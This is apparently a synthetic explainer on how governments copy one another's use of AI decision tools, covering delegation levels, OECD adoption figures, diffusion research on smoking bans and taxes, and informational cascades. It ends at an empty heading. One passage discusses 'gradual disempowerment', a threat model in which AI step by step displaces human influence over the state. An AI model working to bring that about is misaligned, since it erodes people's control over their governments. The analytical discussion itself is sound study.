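# How governments copy one another's use of AI in decision-making, and whether copying concentrates control

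## What it means for governments to adopt AI decision-making and to copy one another

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, which tax returns to audit, whether a building plan meets the code and who may cross a border. One government's use of AI can spread to others when a city hears what its neighbour has bought, a ministry reads about a pilot abroad or a funder attaches conditions to a grant. Political scientists have studied this kind of copying for decades in areas such as corporate tax, pension reform and smoking bans, and have identified four causes: learning, competition, emulation and coercion. There is much less direct research on how governments copy one another's use of AI, so many claims about it are inferred from the older work. Do the same four causes spread AI through government? If so, does the spread give a few companies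 and central offices control that many officials and the public used to share?

An AI decision tool is software that makes, ranks or recommends official decisions. It can be a simple risk score or an AI agent, a program that completes a whole procedure by itself. Defining the category is partly a political matter, because the definition determines which systems a law will cover. New York City convened a task force on automated decision systems in 2018. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) recounts that its members spent the first several months failing to agree on what they were supposed to study, including whether an Excel spreadsheet counted. A broad definition seems safer. Levy and colleagues point out that even fairly simple hand-written formulas can matter in policy, and a claimant's loss is the same whether a simple formula or a more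 complex system takes away the benefit.

### Four degrees of delegation

The share of a decision that software takes over matters more than the technique it uses. *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Roehl, 2022) distinguishes six types of automated decision-making, from minimal automation to autonomous decisions. Four levels are enough for most purposes: a tool can inform an official, recommend a decision, decide subject to review, or decide alone.

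Los Angeles County uses a model to inform its agencies' decisions about whom to help. The model combines records from social services, health care, housing and employment programmes to estimate which households are likely to lose their homes. Agencies then contact those households and offer help. The programme has served more than 700 people since 2021, according to *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026). A low score does not directly deny anyone help, but staff may never hear of a family that barely appears in the records.

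Seattle's permit office uses AI for a mild form of recommending. Its CivCheck software checks architectural plans for completeness and compliance with local codes, then returns structured comments before a human reviews the application. The city expects this to halve the permit cycle. Inspectors keep their official role, but an applicant who fixes everything the software flags has already changed the plans to fit its interpretation of the code.

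New York State's Department of Labor went further when unemployment claims, many of them fraudulent, surged during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its system gives each application a risk score, suspends or denies payment, and refers flagged cases for review, often with no human input in the early stages. State officials credit it with stopping more than $30 billion in fraudulent claims. Dedyaev lists false positives and limited avenues of appeal among its problems. The system makes decisions that people review later, so a claimant's payment can stop before anyone has looked at the case.

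The clearest example of a tool that decides alone is in German income tax and related taxes. Since 2017 German law has let tax offices issue, correct and revoke assessments entirely by automated means, as long as nothing in the case calls for an official. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of the country's law on automated administration, lists three ways a return still reaches a human: the risk-management software flags it, staff select it in a random check, or the taxpayer requests it in a special section of the form. Germany's general administrative code is stricter. It allows full automation only where a specific legal provision permits it and an official would have had no discretion anyway. There are still few practical examples under that code, mainly broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration. Most of the algorithms that German authorities use in decisions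 are also deterministic, meaning they follow fixed rules and always give the same answer for the same input. The clearest public case of a machine deciding alone is therefore fairly old-fashioned software, used where the law leaves little discretion.

These labels describe the formal arrangement, which can differ from practice. People tend to overrate algorithms and accept their suggestions uncritically, which is called automation bias. An official who does this turns a recommendation into a decision without any change in the rules. The European Court of Justice addressed this problem in a private-sector case about Schufa, a German company whose credit scores banks use when deciding on loans. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it so heavily that it largely determines a refusal. The ruling therefore covers cases where a human merely approves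 the algorithm's output. But a commentator cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer objects that it makes the law less clear, because it is easy to establish whether a human took part but not whether that person had any real influence. Counts based on official descriptions will thus tend to understate how many tools in effect make decisions.

### How common the tools are

The broadest figures on government use of AI come from *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The OECD surveyed its member governments, and all except Germany and the United States took part. Of the 36 that did, 35 use AI in at least one area of government.

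| Area of government | Countries using AI, 2023 survey | Countries using AI, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Oversight and accountability | not measured | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Three countries joined between the two rounds, which could account for only part of the rise. Even if all three use AI internally, the number among the original 33 rose from 23 to at least 28. The same check shows no certain increase for policymaking. The newer answers describe 2023 and 2024, so they are about two years old, and the field has moved quickly since.

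A bigger problem is that the survey counts a country as using AI in public services even if it has only one chatbot, and much of the activity it covers is clerical. Governments in 64% of the countries use generative AI for at least one purpose. The most common use, in 20 of the 36 countries, is helping public servants with drafting, searching and similar tasks, followed by producing summaries and reports and by writing material for the public. Korea has a system that drafts requests for proposals. Britain's Parlex finds what members of parliament have said on a subject, so that ministers can prepare. The OECD interprets the pattern as caution, with governments preferring to help staff work faster rather than automate decisions. Because much of this activity does not involve AI decision tools, the 97% headline figure is a poor guide to how many decisions have moved from officials to AI.

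That survey leaves out the United States, where Dedyaev compares thirty cases: ten federal, ten state and ten city. He sorts them into systems for control, which detect violations, restrict access or monitor people, and systems for support, which widen access to services or lighten the workload. He concludes that control dominates at the federal level, that states mix the two, and that cities mostly use AI for support. But he classifies five of the ten federal cases as control, compared with four of the state cases and two of the city ones, so the levels differ less than his conclusion suggests. The thirty cases are also not a representative sample, and he does not claim they are. Two of the state cases are laws regulating AI, in Colorado and Texas, rather than uses of it, and the federal cases include a Mars rover, a weather model and a mail sorter.

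The comparison is more useful for understanding delegation. Dedyaev finds that city systems rarely automate binding decisions and instead change how staff prepare them, as in Seattle. At the other extreme, a federal system matches travellers' faces against visa and passport photographs at the border, and officers step in mainly when the system errs or a traveller appeals. Federal use is also growing fast. The government's own inventory of AI uses more than doubled within a year, but the total doesn't distinguish uses that resemble the face matching from those that resemble the mail sorter.

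### Policy diffusion and its four causes

Policy diffusion is the process by which one jurisdiction's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. A jurisdiction here is any country, state, city, agency or other unit with its own power to adopt a policy. Writing about the worldwide spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) contrast diffusion with the null hypothesis that governments decide independently, each responding to its own circumstances. That hypothesis is plausible for AI. The United States has more than 90,000 local governments, and Levy and colleagues describe pressures that many of them share: tight budgets, conditions on the grants they receive, and highly visible duties such as deciding which buildings to inspect. Thousands of them could buy similar software in the same few years without looking at one another's choices.

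Suppose a city is deciding whether to buy a fraud-detection system for benefit claims, and its neighbour bought one last year. The four causes would affect the city's decision as follows.

- Learning means adopting or rejecting a policy because of its results elsewhere: the city looks at how much money its neighbour recovered and how many honest claimants it cut off, and buys or declines accordingly.
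- Competition means adopting because a rival's adoption would otherwise cost one money, residents, security or power: the city buys because it fears that fraudsters will now file their claims in the one place nearby without a system.
- Emulation means adopting because respected peers have done so and it looks proper or modern, whatever the results: the city buys because well-run cities have such systems and it wants to be one of them.
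- Coercion means adopting because a stronger body orders it or attaches money, access or penalties to it: the city buys because the state has made next year's welfare grant depend on it.

If the city buys only because of a shortfall in its own budget, and would have done so even if its neighbour had not acted, no diffusion has taken place.

Real cases are harder to classify. A city that studies only the results of places it already admires is somewhere between learning and emulation, and Simmons and colleagues concede that the line there is hard to draw. Scholars also disagree about whether coercion belongs on the list. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, a review of the field, would reserve the word diffusion for influence between equals, which excludes orders from above, but he covers coercion because a large part of the literature does. For AI, the label matters less than the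 effect, since a single grant condition could put the same software into fifty offices.

The four studies that Simmons and colleagues introduced dealt with investment treaties, corporate tax, cuts to public employment and democratisation, not software. The four causes are well-tested categories for policies of that sort, but applying them to AI decision tools is an inference until someone measures it.

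Diffusion also does not always make policies more alike, an outcome called convergence. Gilardi treats diffusion as a process and convergence as one of its possible outcomes. A city that studies its neighbour's fraud system and decides not to buy one has learned from the neighbour but ended up with a different policy. Copying at one level of government can even hold back adoption at another. In research on American smoking bans that Gilardi reviews, widespread city bans reduced the pressure on some state governments to pass their own, particularly where the state legislature was weakly professionalised. In states with more professional legislatures, city bans made a state law more likely.

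How much copying makes governments alike depends largely on what they copy. Gilardi borrows a distinction between principles, which set a direction and leave the design open, and models, which prescribe one complete design. Universal health coverage is a principle, and countries that adopted it did so in quite different ways. Chile's pension privatisation was a model, and models tend to spread with fewer changes. In the extreme case, Venezuela copied Mexico's law on tax havens so literally that the text still referred to the Mexican constitution. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it was on Mexico's blacklist. A national AI strategy looks like a principle, while a packaged product that a company sells to one city after another looks much more like a model. There is therefore some reason to expect purchased AI to bring more convergence than AI strategies do, though this too is an inference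 from pensions and health care.

### From copying to lost influence

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument about the state starts from the fact that governments have so far needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. They expect rivalry between states to be one of the pressures to adopt AI, which links their argument to copying. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like this one and argues that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption.

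To get from a city eyeing its neighbour's software to a loss of human influence over the state, four things have to be true:

1. Copying speeds adoption, so that governments take up AI decision tools sooner, or in greater numbers, than they would if each chose alone.
2. Adoption moves real decisions to AI, and not only the drafting and searching around them.
3. Adopters end on a few shared suppliers, or on central platforms that take over what many separate offices used to do.
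4. This reduces human influence over the state and is hard to reverse.

Each of the four links can fail on its own. Copying doesn't speed up adoption if every city would have bought the fraud system anyway to close the same budget gap. A city may buy the system, but its caseworkers may ignore the flags. Neighbours may buy from different companies or build their own. A council that shares a supplier with others can still keep its influence if it can inspect the rules, overturn the results and afford to change supplier. The claim needs all four links to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about 24%.

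Control could also become concentrated without copying, because a national government can move all its offices onto one platform on its own initiative. Human influence might still shrink in that case, and measures aimed at copying would do little to stop it.

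## How researchers detect copying and tell its causes apart

Nobody can observe whether a government would have adopted an AI decision tool without its neighbours' example. If two neighbouring cities bought similar software a year apart, the second may well have copied the first, but both may instead have faced the same backlog of claims or met the same salesperson when a new product came out. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare this kind of coincidence to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain, who all do the same thing without influencing one another.

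Copying is probably harder to tell apart from independent adoption with AI than with most policies. A city can ban smoking in restaurants in any year, but a capable language model becomes available to every city in the same month, so purchases would bunch together even if no city copied another.

Researchers often neglect the distinction. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke, 2026) reviews 25 years of articles in a leading journal on American state politics. Of the 79 relevant articles, 30 had no measure of influence between governments and explained each state's choice entirely by conditions inside that state.

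### Event history analysis

The standard statistical tool is event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a government adopts a policy in a given year if it has not done so already. Political scientists took it up after a 1990 study of American state lotteries. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) describes the procedure. The researcher builds a table with one row per government per year, starting when the first government adopts. Each row holds a 1 if the government adopted that year and a 0 if it did not. A government has no rows after the year it adopts. Governments that never adopt stay in the table with a 0 for every year, so they also inform the estimate.

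The researcher then fits a formula to the table. A common version is:

chance of adopting this year = 1/(1+exp(-(a + bN + cX)))

N is the number of peers that have already adopted, and X is a local condition such as a budget shortfall. The baseline is a, the weight of the peers is b, and the weight of the local condition is c. If b is zero, the peers' choices make no difference.

If a = -3, b = 0.5 and X = 0, a city with no adopting peers has a chance of adopting of 1/(1+exp(3)), or about 5% a year. With three adopting peers, the sum in the brackets rises from -3 to -1.5, and the chance rises to about 18%. If the number of peers stays the same, the first city has a 22% chance of adopting within five years and the second a 63% chance. Researchers usually report such effects as changes in the odds, which are the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting. Here each extra peer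 multiplies the odds by about 1.65.

The method can also mislead. Suppose, in the same example, that peers have no influence, so b is zero, but a cheap new product raises a from -3 to -1.5 during the years in which three peers happen to buy. The yearly chance still climbs from 5% to 18%, and a researcher who leaves the product out of the formula will attribute the increase to the peers. The usual remedy is to add a separate term for each year, which accounts for anything that affects all governments at once, but not for a sales campaign that reaches one region before the next.

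Estimates of copying can also change as more governments adopt a policy. Mallinson and Jansa took 83 policies that at least 42 American states eventually adopted, and reran a simple analysis of each one as they added each year of adoptions. The estimated influence of neighbours changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted. For some policies, it gained and lost statistical significance even after that, and it was significant at any stage for only 22 of the 83. They mention that studies they have reviewed for journals sometimes rest on 8 to 12 adoptions. A 2018 study of medical marijuana laws found that states followed their ideological allies, but the pattern disappeared when the same researchers added later adoptions. An early study of an AI decision tool could therefore be right about the first adopters without its findings applying to later ones.

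### Smoking restrictions in 675 cities

The best-known attempt to separate all four causes is *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008), a study of smoking policies in the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 residents from 1975 to 2000. Shipan and Volden recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or limited young people's access to cigarettes. They used a separate measure for each cause and controlled for local conditions such as income, education and the number of smokers in the state. What they call imitation is close to emulation.

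| Cause | What Shipan and Volden measured | Effect on a city's odds of adopting, with each cause tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already living under other cities' restrictions | 49% higher for every ten percentage points |
| Competition | Population of cities within ten miles that had no restriction, relative to the city's own population | 33% lower for a rise of one standard deviation |
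| Emulation | Whether the nearest bigger city had adopted | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law | 26% lower |
| Coercion | Whether state law barred or limited local action | 94% lower |

The competition effect is negative because a city that banned smoking before its neighbours did risked losing restaurant customers to them, so cities waited for others to act first.

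The effect of emulation appears very large in the table, but much of it came from other causes. When Shipan and Volden put all the causes into one model, the estimate for the nearest bigger city fell by more than half, so the odds of adoption were roughly 58% higher instead of three times as high. Most of the drop came from adding the learning measure, so a study that tested only emulation would have badly overstated its effect.

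They then tested how long each effect lasted by replacing the current measures with two-year-old ones. The emulation estimate fell again, by almost half, and was barely distinguishable from zero. The learning and competition estimates each fell by less than a quarter. This fits the theory that a city wanting to resemble a leading city copies it promptly or moves on to something else, while evidence stays useful and rival cities keep competing. The difference in duration is one of the few signs that could help identify emulation in other fields, including AI.

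Small cities were the most susceptible to emulation and competition. An adoption by the nearest bigger city raised a city's odds of adopting by 59% at a population of 50,000 and by 34% at 500,000, and the effect vanished at about 1.2 million. Fear of losing business to an equally large neighbour disappeared at a population of about 147,000. But learning was stronger in large cities, which Shipan and Volden attribute to their bigger and more professional governments. State laws held back large and small cities about equally.

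Two of these measures would transfer badly to AI. The learning measure counts how many people live under a policy, without measuring its results, on the assumption that a policy which spreads and survives has probably worked. Shipan and Volden defend this assumption for smoking restrictions, which health research supported and cities rarely repealed. They concede that weak evidence of success would make it harder to know what cities had learned, and the evidence for many AI decision tools is weak. The coercion measure captures states displacing or blocking local action, whereas the spread of AI would depend more on orders and grants that push governments to adopt it. The 94% figure is good evidence that a higher government can control a lower one, but it can't be used to estimate how far a grant condition would spread software.

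### Patterns across hundreds of policies

A single study's result could be a fluke, so *Growth and gaps* (2021), a meta-analysis by Daniel Mallinson, combines results from research on American states. In *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?*, his summary of the meta-analysis, Mallinson reports finding 185 articles from 1990 to 2018 that contained 507 usable statistical models. On average, a state was more likely to adopt a policy when its neighbours had done so, and less likely when the earlier adopters were ideologically distant from it. The pattern varied by type of policy. Neighbours and ideological allies both strongly influenced the adoption of morality policies. States also followed their neighbours on policies about how government itself works, which are probably the nearest match to AI decision tools, but federal intervention made states less likely to adopt them.

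These averages are probably too high. Mallinson found signs of a file-drawer problem for both neighbours and ideology, meaning that studies that find no effect tend to stay unpublished. He also lists social welfare and local government, where AI decision tools are common, among the topics that scholars have barely covered.

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, avoid part of the file-drawer problem by analysing the laws directly. They started mainly from a database of more than 700 state policies, added others from economics papers, and dropped those that did not fit their categories. This left 602 policies adopted between the 1950s and 2020. For each state that had not yet passed a law, they checked whether the states most similar to it had adopted the law more often than chance would predict. They measured similarity separately by location,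 demographics, presidential voting and party control of the state government. Each comparison gives a score from -1 to +1. When 16 states have adopted a law, for example, the location score is about zero if 5 of them are among the 15 nearest states and almost 1 if 10 are.

Location mattered throughout. A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with about 43% higher odds of adoption in the 1970s and about 52% higher odds in the 2010s. Politics changed far more, with the increase in odds associated with similar presidential voting rising from about 11% to 62%. Party control was an inconsistent predictor before 2000 but the strongest by the 2010s. Where one party held the governorship and both chambers, adoption by states under the same party was associated with about 90% higher odds. *Who Are Your Neighbors?*, also by Mallinson, also reports that geography has become less important relative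 to other factors, but it describes a decline in neighbours' influence, whereas DellaVigna and Kim see steady influence that is now weaker than that of party.

States under the same party may pass similar laws because their voters want similar laws. DellaVigna and Kim tested this by controlling for voters' policy views and for migration between states, a rough measure of information flows. The geographic and demographic effects shrank by nearly half, but the effect of party control barely changed. They also found that, since 2000, states that went from divided to single-party government have become more likely to pass laws that their ruling party favours, but no more likely to pass bipartisan ones. Even so, they do not interpret their main estimates as causal, because a shared lobbyist could produce the same pattern as copying.

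Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, suggests that local need can have little effect on whether a government adopts a policy. States joined the original programme in the 1960s in an order unrelated to how they voted. When the federal government offered to pay nearly all the cost of an expansion in the 2010s, adoption followed party lines, even though Republican-leaning states had more residents who stood to gain.

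All of this concerns laws, and how much of it applies to software is an open question. An agency can often sign a software contract without a vote in the legislature. Party may therefore matter less for a fraud-detection system than for a law on facial recognition, but these data don't test that inference.

### When learning looks like competition

Even if a researcher could prove that one government influenced another, the cause might remain unclear. Corporate tax is the standard example. European governments cut their rates repeatedly between 1981 and 2007, and studies found that they responded to one another's changes. Economists mostly read this as competition for mobile investment, in which a country that keeps its rate high while its neighbours cut theirs will lose companies.

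In *Learning and International Policy Diffusion*, Becker and Davies (2013) built a model that excludes competition but produces much the same pattern. In the model, no country's tax rate affects any other country's revenue or welfare. The best rate depends on a fact that no government knows, such as how much tax people evade.

1. Each government sets a rate and observes its own results, which chance partly distorts.
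2. It sees the rates that other governments have chosen, but not their results.
3. It works out what the others must have experienced to choose those rates, and revises its own view of the unknown fact.
4. It sets a new rate, unless the cost of changing outweighs the expected gain.

Suppose two otherwise identical countries start with tax rates of 40% and 30%. Each treats the other's rate as evidence about which rate is best, and both move towards 35%. Anyone watching the first country would see it cut its tax after noticing its neighbour's lower rate, and would probably call that tax competition.

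The model can also explain other familiar findings. Governments change their tax rates only occasionally because change is costly. Large countries may lead because their results are less noisy, so others give their choices more weight, though Becker and Davies call this point speculative. Whether governments are competing or learning matters because competition can push taxes too low to pay for public services, while learning brings each country closer to the rate that suits it.

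The model shows that a correlation between neighbours' policies is not enough to establish its cause. It does not show that learning caused the tax cuts, and Becker and Davies do not deny that countries compete. The model alone also cannot explain why rates fell instead of rising, since that depends on where countries began. Their paper is preliminary, and several proofs are still to be added.

Learning and competition are also hard to tell apart when a city buys fraud-detection software. A neighbour's successful system gives the city evidence that the software works, and it may also drive fraudsters across the boundary. Under either explanation, the city is more likely to buy the better its neighbour's results are. Distance could help to separate the two. A city can learn just as much from a good result a thousand miles away, but a system that far away won't drive fraudsters into the city.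 Shipan and Volden used the same reasoning when they limited competition to cities within ten miles.

### Disputes over the list of four

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as evidence for each cause. Maggetti and Gilardi examined 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and compared the cause researchers said they were studying with what they measured. Researchers often measured structural equivalence, meaning that two governments occupy similar positions in a network. They used it 13 times as an indicator of competition, 12 times for emulation and 6 times for learning. They also used geographic closeness for all three, so the same data could support three different conclusions, depending on the label the researcher chose.

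Under the minimum standards Maggetti and Gilardi propose, a measure of learning must include how well the policy worked elsewhere, a measure of emulation must show how other governments' adoption changed what seemed appropriate, and a measure of competition must identify the actual rivals. Only 18 of the 47 learning indicators in their sample concerned a policy's success. The smoking study, though carefully designed, also falls short of the standard for learning because it measured only the opportunity to learn.

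Some critics think the categories of causes (learning, competition, coercion and emulation) are themselves faulty, and better indicators would not satisfy them. Scholars drew the categories from the findings of earlier studies rather than from a theory, and critics argue that each one now mixes several ideas. Learning can mean one official revising an estimate or a community of experts agreeing on what counts as knowledge. Competition covers rivalry, but governments that affect one another may also agree on a joint standard. Coercion includes both a great power's threats and the conditions for joining the European Union, which rest on law and formal agreement. Emulation covers whatever does not fit the other categories.

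The critics also consider the list unbalanced because three of its four causes treat governments as calculating their own interests, and three assume that the governments involved are equals. They would instead start by asking whether officials weigh consequences or act on shared ideas and norms, and whether the governments are on an equal footing. Combining the answers gives four types of diffusion, driven by interests, rights, ideology and recognition.

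The party effect that DellaVigna and Kim found supports part of this complaint. A state that copies its political allies might be learning from sources it trusts or emulating peers it respects, and party loyalty doesn't clearly fit any of the four causes. The four causes are still useful for studying AI, because researchers look for different evidence of each: results, rivals, reputations, or orders and money. A single purchase can have more than one cause.

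### What a test for AI decision tools would need

Mallinson and Jansa cite two 2024 studies of how AI policies have spread across American states, and warn that such early analyses may describe only one stage of the process. Other researchers have used trade data to track the spread of surveillance AI, or have studied the spread of AI registers and school guidance on AI. But a state's policy on AI differs from an agency's decision to let software rank benefit claims, so evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about the other.

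A direct test could keep the formula above but replace the single count of peers, N, with separate measures. One would count peers whose tools had produced good published results, a second would count nearby rivals, and a third would count admired peers whatever their results. A fourth would record any order or funding condition from above. To fill in those measures, a researcher would need several kinds of record:

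- **Dated adoptions.** The dates should cover pilots, contracts and cancellations, and the data should include governments that considered a tool and declined it. The release date and price of each product belong here too, because they help to separate influence from a common response to new technology.
- **Supplier names.** If cities buy from the same company in the order in which its sales staff visited them, the company may be driving the spread. If they buy similar tools from different companies soon after a respected peer adopts one, a single sales campaign is a poor explanation.
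- **Contracts.** These can reveal whether the software informs, recommends or decides, and whether a grant paid for it. Without them, a drafting assistant and a system that suspends payments would both count as one adoption.
- **Stated reasons.** Council minutes, tender documents and interviews can show whom officials were watching. Matthews and Boehmke describe studies that simply asked state policymakers which other states they relied on for information.

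Researchers need to check the reasons officials give, because an official who bought a system to look modern has an incentive to cite savings instead. One way to do this is to compare dates. If a city says it acted on its neighbour's results but signed the contract before any results existed, it did not learn from them.

Researchers may have enough local adopters to study, because the United States has so many local governments that a popular tool could soon pass the 20 or so adoptions at which the estimates for states began to stabilize. They are more likely to lack records. Mallinson and Jansa know of no local or international collection comparable to the large database of state policies they used.

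Even with complete records, researchers could mistake shared needs for copying, because neighbouring governments have needs in common that no database captures. They could reduce this risk by looking for adoptions whose timing had nothing to do with those needs. For example, a county might replace its fraud system only because a ten-year-old contract has expired. The timing is unrelated to this year's conditions in neighbouring counties, so if those counties then become more likely to buy, influence is a much better explanation than shared need.

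## Learning from other governments' results

Learning from other governments' results ought to be the least worrying way for AI decision tools to spread, because a government benefits from an experiment that another has already run. It can also slow the spread, since bad results should deter other governments.

For the city that is considering a fraud-detection system, learning would involve four steps:

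1. The city notices that a neighbour has adopted a system.
2. It judges the results.
3. It revises its estimate of how well the system would work at home.
4. It adopts, declines or waits for better evidence.

Suppose the city starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system is worth buying, and a neighbour's results are right about this 70% of the time. One good result raises the city's estimate to 70%. A second good result, from another city, raises it to about 84%, whereas a bad one brings it back to 50%.

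### States that copied what worked

The clearest evidence that governments can learn this way comes from children's health insurance programmes in American states. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, compared pairs of states in each year from 1998 to 2001 to see whether one had changed its programme to resemble the other's. States were more likely to copy successful programmes than failed ones. They also copied states with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just neighbouring states.

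Two of the details have opposite implications for AI. Success mattered more when a change would lower a programme's costs than when it would raise them. Governments often buy AI to save money, which suggests they would examine results closely. But success also mattered more when a legislature made the change than when an administrative agency did. Because agencies often buy software on their own, results may have less influence on AI purchases.

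Children's insurance was also a fairly easy case. Every state ran a version of the same programme, and the number of poor children it covered was a plain measure of success. Success is harder to measure for a fraud-detection system, which can recover a lot of money while cutting off honest claimants. A city that looks only at the money will think the system worked. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) points out that lawmakers learn from political success as well as policy success. Recovered money is better publicity than a low error rate.

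Governments can also be selective about whose results they notice. *What is new in the study of policy diffusion?* (Meseguer and Gilardi, 2009) describes a study of public employment in 26 mostly rich countries. Governments responded to economic growth in countries that had cut their public workforces, but ignored good results in countries that had expanded theirs. The researchers attributed this to the free-market thinking that dominated the 1990s. A council already convinced that AI is the future could be just as selective about evidence on software.

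*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) gives another reason for caution about all such findings. It shows that governments learning only from their own experience can produce much of the pattern that scholars accept as diffusion, because a state that discovers for itself what works will end up resembling the states that discovered it earlier.

### When governments see choices but not results

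Learning also fails when a government can see what others chose but not how it turned out. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that even rational decision-makers in this position soon stop using their own evidence, a result they called an informational cascade.

Their model applies easily to cities buying software. Before any trials, a tool is equally likely to be worth buying or not. Each city runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The cities decide in turn, and each sees the earlier cities' decisions but not their trial results. A city whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

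- City A follows its own trial.
- City B can work out A's trial result from A's decision. If A bought and B's trial also went well, B buys. If B's trial went badly, the two results cancel out and B tosses a coin.
- City C sees that A and B both bought. It infers that A's trial went well and that B's probably did. Even if C's own trial went badly, there is still about a 57% chance that the tool is worth having, so C buys.
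- City D learns nothing from C's purchase, because C would have bought whatever its trial showed. D is therefore in the position C was in and also buys, as does every later city.

If A and B both decline, the same reasoning leads every later city to decline.

Suppose the tool is good. The chance that A and B both buy is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%, and the chance that both decline is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases, one buys and the other declines, so their decisions cancel out and the next two cities start again. Cascades therefore settle on the wrong choice in 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%, of cases. If the tool is bad, the chance that nearly every city buys it is also about 25%.

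Watching what other cities choose is barely better than a city trusting its own trial, which would be wrong 30% of the time. If 21 cities shared their trial results and followed what most of the trials showed, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time. Together the cities have enough evidence to choose well, but it never becomes public.

A cascade is also fragile because it rests on the first few trials, however many cities have joined since. Suppose somebody publishes a negative evaluation of the tool that is no more reliable than one city's trial. A city whose own trial went badly now puts the chance that the tool is good at 36% and declines, while a city whose trial went well still buys. Decisions again depend on each city's own trial, so later cities can learn from them. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public information on a sequence of 1,000 decision-makers whose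 private evidence is right 75% of the time. With no public information, 81% end up in the correct cascade, compared with 98% when there are an average of ten public releases over the sequence.

However, published outcomes do not guarantee a good choice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of the theory, describes a model in which everyone sees the payoff of every choice people make, but people can still settle permanently on an acceptable option without ever trying a better one. For example, cities could learn from one another that a fraud-detection system pays for itself and never find out whether clearer application forms would have prevented more errors.

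It also matters which decisions are visible. In another model from the review, people see how many others have adopted a product but not how many declined, and they don't know how late they are deciding. With enough people, a cascade of adoption then always forms, whether or not the product is good. The market for government software may be close to this model, because cities have a contract to announce when they buy a system but usually nothing to announce when they decide against one. A city that knows it is deciding late can infer from a short list of buyers that others may have declined.

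### What governments can see of AI decision tools

Cascade theory predicts trouble for AI decision tools if governments can see one another's purchases more easily than the results. No study has measured a cascade in this market, but evidence on disclosure suggests that results are hard to find. In January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published a check of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (iTnews) reports that only four disclosed on their websites that they automated decisions, and those four were unclear about how. Another government trying to learn from these agencies would have struggled to find out what they used, let alone how well it worked. Public registers of AI systems could fill part of this gap if they included results.

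The German state of Baden-Württemberg offers one example of a good evaluation. It tested a predictive policing system called PRECOBS and invited outside researchers to review it. The state drew on their review when it decided not to keep the system. A report like this gives other police forces better evidence of whether a system works than a long list of its buyers does.

*AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026), a survey of local officials in Pennsylvania, gives some idea of what smaller governments want to know. It received 35 responses, mostly from senior staff in places with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Officials said the most helpful support would be basic training and seeing how peer governments in their region use AI. Formal reports and written guidance were much less popular than live exchanges with peers. Half named a lack of staff expertise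 as the biggest barrier to responsible adoption, while 38% named budgets.

The sample is small and self-selected, and most of the reported use is writing, summarising and note-taking, not deciding cases. Still, the preference for peers matters because a frank conversation can reveal private evidence that a purchase doesn't show, including what went wrong. But a neighbour may only report that the town bought a product and is happy with it, which adds little to what the purchase already shows. Even frank conversations may not be enough if each town talks to only one other. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their review that wrong cascades can last forever even when each decision-maker learns the private evidence of the one immediately before.

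The shortage of expertise is probably a bigger problem. A township with no one who can test software can't run a trial, so it has no results of its own to ignore. According to the review, if investigating takes even a little money or effort, people eventually stop gathering their own evidence and copy others instead.

Suppliers have an interest in filling this gap with case studies. Suppose ten cities buy a tool, it works well in three, and the supplier writes up those three. An eleventh city would read about three successes and no failures, and would be misled even if every account were accurate. This is an inference from suppliers' incentives, because it is unknown how often officials rely on case studies in place of an evaluation. Buyers have similar incentives. New York's $30 billion fraud figure, for example, came from officials with good reason to defend their system. Suppliers and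 buyers can also keep unfavourable evidence private. Recanati (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*, reports that suppliers resist disclosure by citing intellectual property, and that Serbia's labour ministry repeatedly refused requests for information about its welfare system.

New products may weaken cascades even without better evidence. In the theory, people can return to their own judgement even if they only suspect that circumstances have changed, and AI models change every few months. This turnover also makes evaluations outdated, because a careful study of a 2023 system may be of little use in judging its replacement.

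### Well-documented failures

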